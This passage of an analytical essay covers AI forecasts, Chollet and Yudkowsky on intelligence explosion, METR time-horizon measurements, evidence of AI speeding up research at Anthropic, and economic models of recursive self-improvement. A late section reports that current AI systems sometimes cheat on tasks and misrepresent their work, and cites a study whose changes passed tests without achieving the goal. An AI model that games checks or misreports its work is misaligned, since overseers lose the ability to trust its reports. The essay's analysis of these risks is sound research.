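Constantin had said in advance what would count as a major or minor advance. She counted neural networks themselves and backpropagation as major, and new network designs, such as the convolutional networks used for images, as minor. By that standard the transformer is a minor advance. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is probably minor too, since it still relies on backpropagation, and DeepMind had already used rewards to train networks on Atari games by 2015. Constantin was therefore right to reject the view that even minor advances would be unnecessary, but she seems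 to have been wrong that a major one would be needed, at least for reasoning.

Marcus instead distinguishes pure scaling from new methods. He wrote in Fortune in February 2025 that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". Reasoning models fit this claim, because their developers added a new kind of training instead of only enlarging the old one. But developers can scale up the new training too, so the distinction depends on what counts as scaling. Marcus was undecided about OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, writing that they could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that would not work outside mathematics.

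For a forecaster, whether reasoning models count as a breakthrough matters less than how long they took to arrive. The argument predicts slow progress only if the new idea takes a long time to arrive. If reasoning models needed a breakthrough, it came quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, seven and a half years after Constantin's essay and two and a half years after Marcus's essay in Nautilus.

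### Chollet's case against an explosion

Not every sceptic relied on the reasoning gap. In 2017 Chollet argued that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, was impossible. His reasons would apply even to an AI that reasoned perfectly:

- Intelligence is always specialised. A human brain is good at being human and might not survive a few days in an octopus's body.
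- Brainpower is not what limits us. People with extremely high IQs do not take over the world, because most of our problem-solving ability lies in tools, books and institutions.
- Self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. Chollet thought physics had advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. As he put it in an AI Podcast interview, improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

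Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). On specialisation, he compared ways of predicting a biased coin. One rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a chance of heads of

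(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 146 heads in 200 tosses, the rule gives 147/202, or about 73 percent, and it works equally well for other coins. A person is more general still and would notice if heads and tails alternated. No method is best for every conceivable sequence, but some work in far more real-world situations than others.

On brainpower, Yudkowsky replied that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets did not show that humans couldn't. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. The world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. He suggested that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, but that would still be enormous.

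Yudkowsky set out only to show that Chollet's arguments fail, not that an intelligence explosion will happen. He refutes the claim that bottlenecks make progress linear. But exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. The factor of fifty is a guess, and Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world. How much bottlenecks would slow AI research is a separate question from whether networks can reason, so the results that undermine Constantin's argument have little bearing on Chollet's.

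### Predictions that have come due

Optimists have made plenty of wrong forecasts too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September. The table also includes an older prediction that cveres mentions.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Machines that can do much of the thinking on military problems | 1980 | Missed |
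| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
| Not named in the scorecard | AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Came true |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90 percent of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | AI is smarter than any human | 2025 | Missed |

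The site picks the loudest predictions, so one success in five is not a fair measure of optimists in general. But it is informative that the prediction that came true was the one that depended most directly on multi-step reasoning, the ability that networks supposedly lacked. Hinton's prediction failed for other reasons as well. Marcus noted in Nautilus that radiology systems used the image but little or none of the text describing the patient's history.

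Sceptics have a better record when they bet against a specific date. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered Musk a bet against the 2025 forecast, and he would have won it. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that automatic checking would help AI more in mathematics than in other fields, and the results so far fit that prediction. The predictions that AI would hit a wall or need a breakthrough had no deadline, so nobody can score them the same way.

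Marcus did commit himself to a date in 2022, after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet against it, and the stake later reached $500,000. He then named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, which The Next Web (2022) published in order from easiest to hardest for people. As Wadhwa (2022), who supported the bet, lists them, they are:

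1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The fifth test, which requires the most expertise from a person, already looks close to being passed. Claude wrote its proof of VP ≠ VNP in Lean as well as in prose, but that proof was its own, and passing the test requires formalizing any proof in the literature. The cooking test seems much further off, since the models that controlled a simulated humanoid could hardly load a dishwasher.

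## What does the evidence imply for recursive self-improvement?

An AI that improves AI has to do the work of researchers in the field, and only part of that work is reasoning. Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model learns mathematics better if its training problems go from easy to hard. The project might look like this:

| Part of the work | In this project | What it mainly needs |
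|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that the order of the problems is worth studying | Judgement |
| Designing an experiment | Comparing different orders while keeping everything else the same | Multi-step reasoning and judgement |
| Writing code | Programs that sort the problems and train and test the models | Multi-step reasoning |
| Running it | Training a model on each order | Computing power and time |
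| Judging the result | Deciding whether a two-point gain is real and would hold for larger models | Multi-step reasoning and judgement |
| Keeping the project on course | Noticing in week three that a bug spoiled the runs of week one | Multi-step reasoning over long stretches, and memory |

Reasoning is thus necessary for recursive self-improvement but not sufficient, because even a model that reasons perfectly has to wait for training runs to finish. Large runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If a project takes three months of human work and then a three-month run, automating all the human work can at most halve the total time.

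AI has automated coding more than any other part of AI research. At Anthropic, its share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. But more code doesn't bring a proportional increase in research. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated how much research output would rise if researchers who had spent half their time coding now produced eight times as much code. In a standard economic model, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The exponent is the share of time researchers had spent coding, and the amount of other work is held constant. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if models write longer programs than people do.

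The evidence on judgement is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study that compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But deciding what to do next in a project is easier than deciding which project to start. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while those of a year ago were clearly below it.

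### Time horizons

METR is best known for measuring *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
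3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where that chance is 50 percent.

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, not how long the model can work. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), so if the trend holds, it will be about 270 hours in November 2027, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. Horizons grew more slowly from 2019 to 2025, doubling around every seven months (METR, 2026), a rate that would only roughly triple the horizon in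 a year.

The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves, because nobody knows exactly how long the hardest tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more that METR used in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also change the doubling time.

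One forecast shows how hard the numbers are to interpret. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast looked much too low, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The figure METR published in November is close to the original forecast, though it is based on different tasks.

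METR also warns against reading a time horizon as the length of a job that AI can take over. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so the human times reflect a capable newcomer rather than someone who has worked on a project for years. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A tenfold rise in the time horizon would therefore matter a lot for writing code, but less for choosing a research question or judging a result.

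### Is AI already speeding up research?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

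The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace.

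Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

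Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the estimate is too high.

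Claude's share of the work also differs from its effect on the pace of progress. If Claude did 26 percent of the work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, the same staff would get about 1.35 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads the easier work and people still spend time supervising it.

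### The growth condition

Faster research today doesn't mean that research will keep getting faster. Discoveries usually become harder to make as a field advances, so each gain in AI's research ability has to produce more than enough progress to offset the rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom are economists, express this as a condition. In simplified notation, progress accelerates without more people or chips only if

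r × m × c > 1

The symbols refer to *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research effort includes work by people and AI, and the computing power used in experiments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r | Percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 percent growth in research effort, when progress is steady | 1 |
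| m | Increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.09, or 9 percent |
| c | Points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.72-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale | 6.5 |

The estimate for r comes from recent history. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff and the computing power for experiments. Companies have therefore had to double their effort for every doubling of efficiency to keep the same pace.

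The estimate for m is much weaker. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

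With these values the product is about 0.6, so the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. To pass the threshold, each point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Suppose the numbers of staff and chips stop growing, and the pace of progress at any given level of difficulty is proportional to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has recently doubled every 7.6 months, and each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the index.

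| | Each point adds 9% | Each point adds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| r × m × c | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Effort needed to keep the same pace after one doubling | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Effort available after one doubling | 1.5 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
| Time for this doubling and the next two | 7.6, 10.3 and 13.9 months | 7.6, 6.7 and 5.9 months |

In the 9 percent case, AI makes a large contribution, but progress still slows unless the company adds people or chips. In the 20 percent case, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Cunningham and colleagues expect m to rise because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

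Chan and colleagues consider the pace of AI progress after full automation. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, then m × c is 1 and the change in pace depends only on r. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held up progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. If r were 1, the rough value given by Cunningham and colleagues, the pace would stay constant. The data are too limited to determine which is right.

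### Review and the length of the cycle

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is χ × a ÷ σ, where a is how much a gain in AI's ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

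Suppose a is 0.3 and σ is 0.2. If none of the benefit is lost, the number is 1.5 and improvements build on one another. If half is lost because people can't review the AI's work fast enough, the number is 0.75 and the effect of each improvement fades. So a company could have an AI that is excellent at research and still be below the threshold.

The time needed to develop a new model also limits the acceleration. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research happens in between. In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that a company has passed the threshold, and this applies to METR's finding about Anthropic too.

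### When computing power is scarce

More AI researchers will propose more experiments, and if the company has no spare chips, many of those experiments will have to wait, which lowers m in the growth condition. Suppose that research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that quadrupling one of them only doubles the total. A model that makes thinking 20 percent more productive per point then multiplies research effort by only √1.2, an increase of about 9.5 percent. The product falls from 1.3 to 0.6, which is below the threshold. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra thinking would add nothing once the chips were fully in use.

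Experiments already use most of the computing power for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 percent of its research computing power on final training runs in 2024. How much this limits progress depends on how well small experiments predict the results for large models. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but nobody knows how widely this will work.

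Some discoveries also help only when models are large. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the company buys more chips.

AI may also help with only part of the work of training a model. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency doesn't quite double, and further improvements to the cheap stage can save at most another 0.01 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

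Revenue from better models can pay for more chips, which would ease the shortage, but factories and data centres take years to build. Politics may add to the delay. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition.

### What published experiments test

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies collected by October 2026 to find out how well researchers test claims that their systems improve themselves. In 90 of the studies, the researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving.

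Chen and colleagues distinguish a better product from a better process. Suppose an AI system revises its own instructions for 20 rounds and ends up solving more programming problems. The product has improved, but the system may have been no better at making improvements in round 20 than in round 1. To test that, researchers need a *swap test*, in which they give the early and late versions of the improvement procedure the same starting system and budget, then check which produces the better successor.

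Of the 90 studies, 90 percent tested the product on something beyond the tasks used in development, but only 60 percent used tasks that had not helped select changes. Only 22 percent evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process, so many of the reported gains could be due to luck. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

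These gaps mean that the literature contains little direct evidence of recursion. They don't show that the claims are false, and the audit covers only published papers, not the companies' internal work. METR's assessment of Anthropic is closer to what is needed, because it examines the pace of research in a real company. But it isn't a swap test either, and METR has to infer AI's share of the acceleration from data that also reflect changes in staff, methods and computing power.

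### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development greatly. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

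Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This is a good reason to expect faster progress in AI research, but weaker evidence about "virtually all tasks". Cunningham and colleagues think any self-sustaining acceleration in the near term is more likely to be narrow, covering work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. They add that a narrow system might discover methods that lead to broader progress, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

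In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 8 percent. These numbers predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so the same people might answer differently now.

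Full automation and an intelligence explosion are also separate predictions. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion, but this doesn't follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that self-improvement could in principle make progress faster than exponential. They expect bottlenecks to slow it down eventually, as happens with growth in nature, but don't know when.

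### Which weaknesses would slow the loop?

Automatic checks can catch many of the errors that add up over a long task. Suppose a project has ten stages and a model completes each one correctly half the time. If a reliable test follows each stage and the model can retry when it fails, it needs about 20 single-stage attempts on average to finish. Without tests, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

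That calculation assumes that the model has a fair chance of succeeding at every stage, which often isn't true. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks that had mixed results. The tasks it always fails require a different method, a better model or a person.

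Running the code doesn't reveal that a model has misunderstood the question. In the project on the order of training problems, a model might accidentally give the easy-to-hard version more training time than the others. The program would run and the score would rise, but the conclusion would be wrong. A reviewer could catch this, but a second copy of the same model might overlook it for the same reason as the first.

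Checks can also reward the wrong thing. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. An AI research system with a faulty test could produce such false improvements very quickly, and people would have to find them.

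Weak vision should matter less in AI research than in robotics, because most results exist as numbers and a model can read the data instead of the chart.

Companies can partly make up for poor judgement by running more experiments. If one idea in ten works and a model can't tell which, it has to test about ten ideas for each success. A researcher who can narrow the ten to three needs at most three tests. Poor judgement would then roughly triple the computing power needed for each discovery. This is practical when a small experiment is enough to test an idea, but not when each idea needs a three-month training run.
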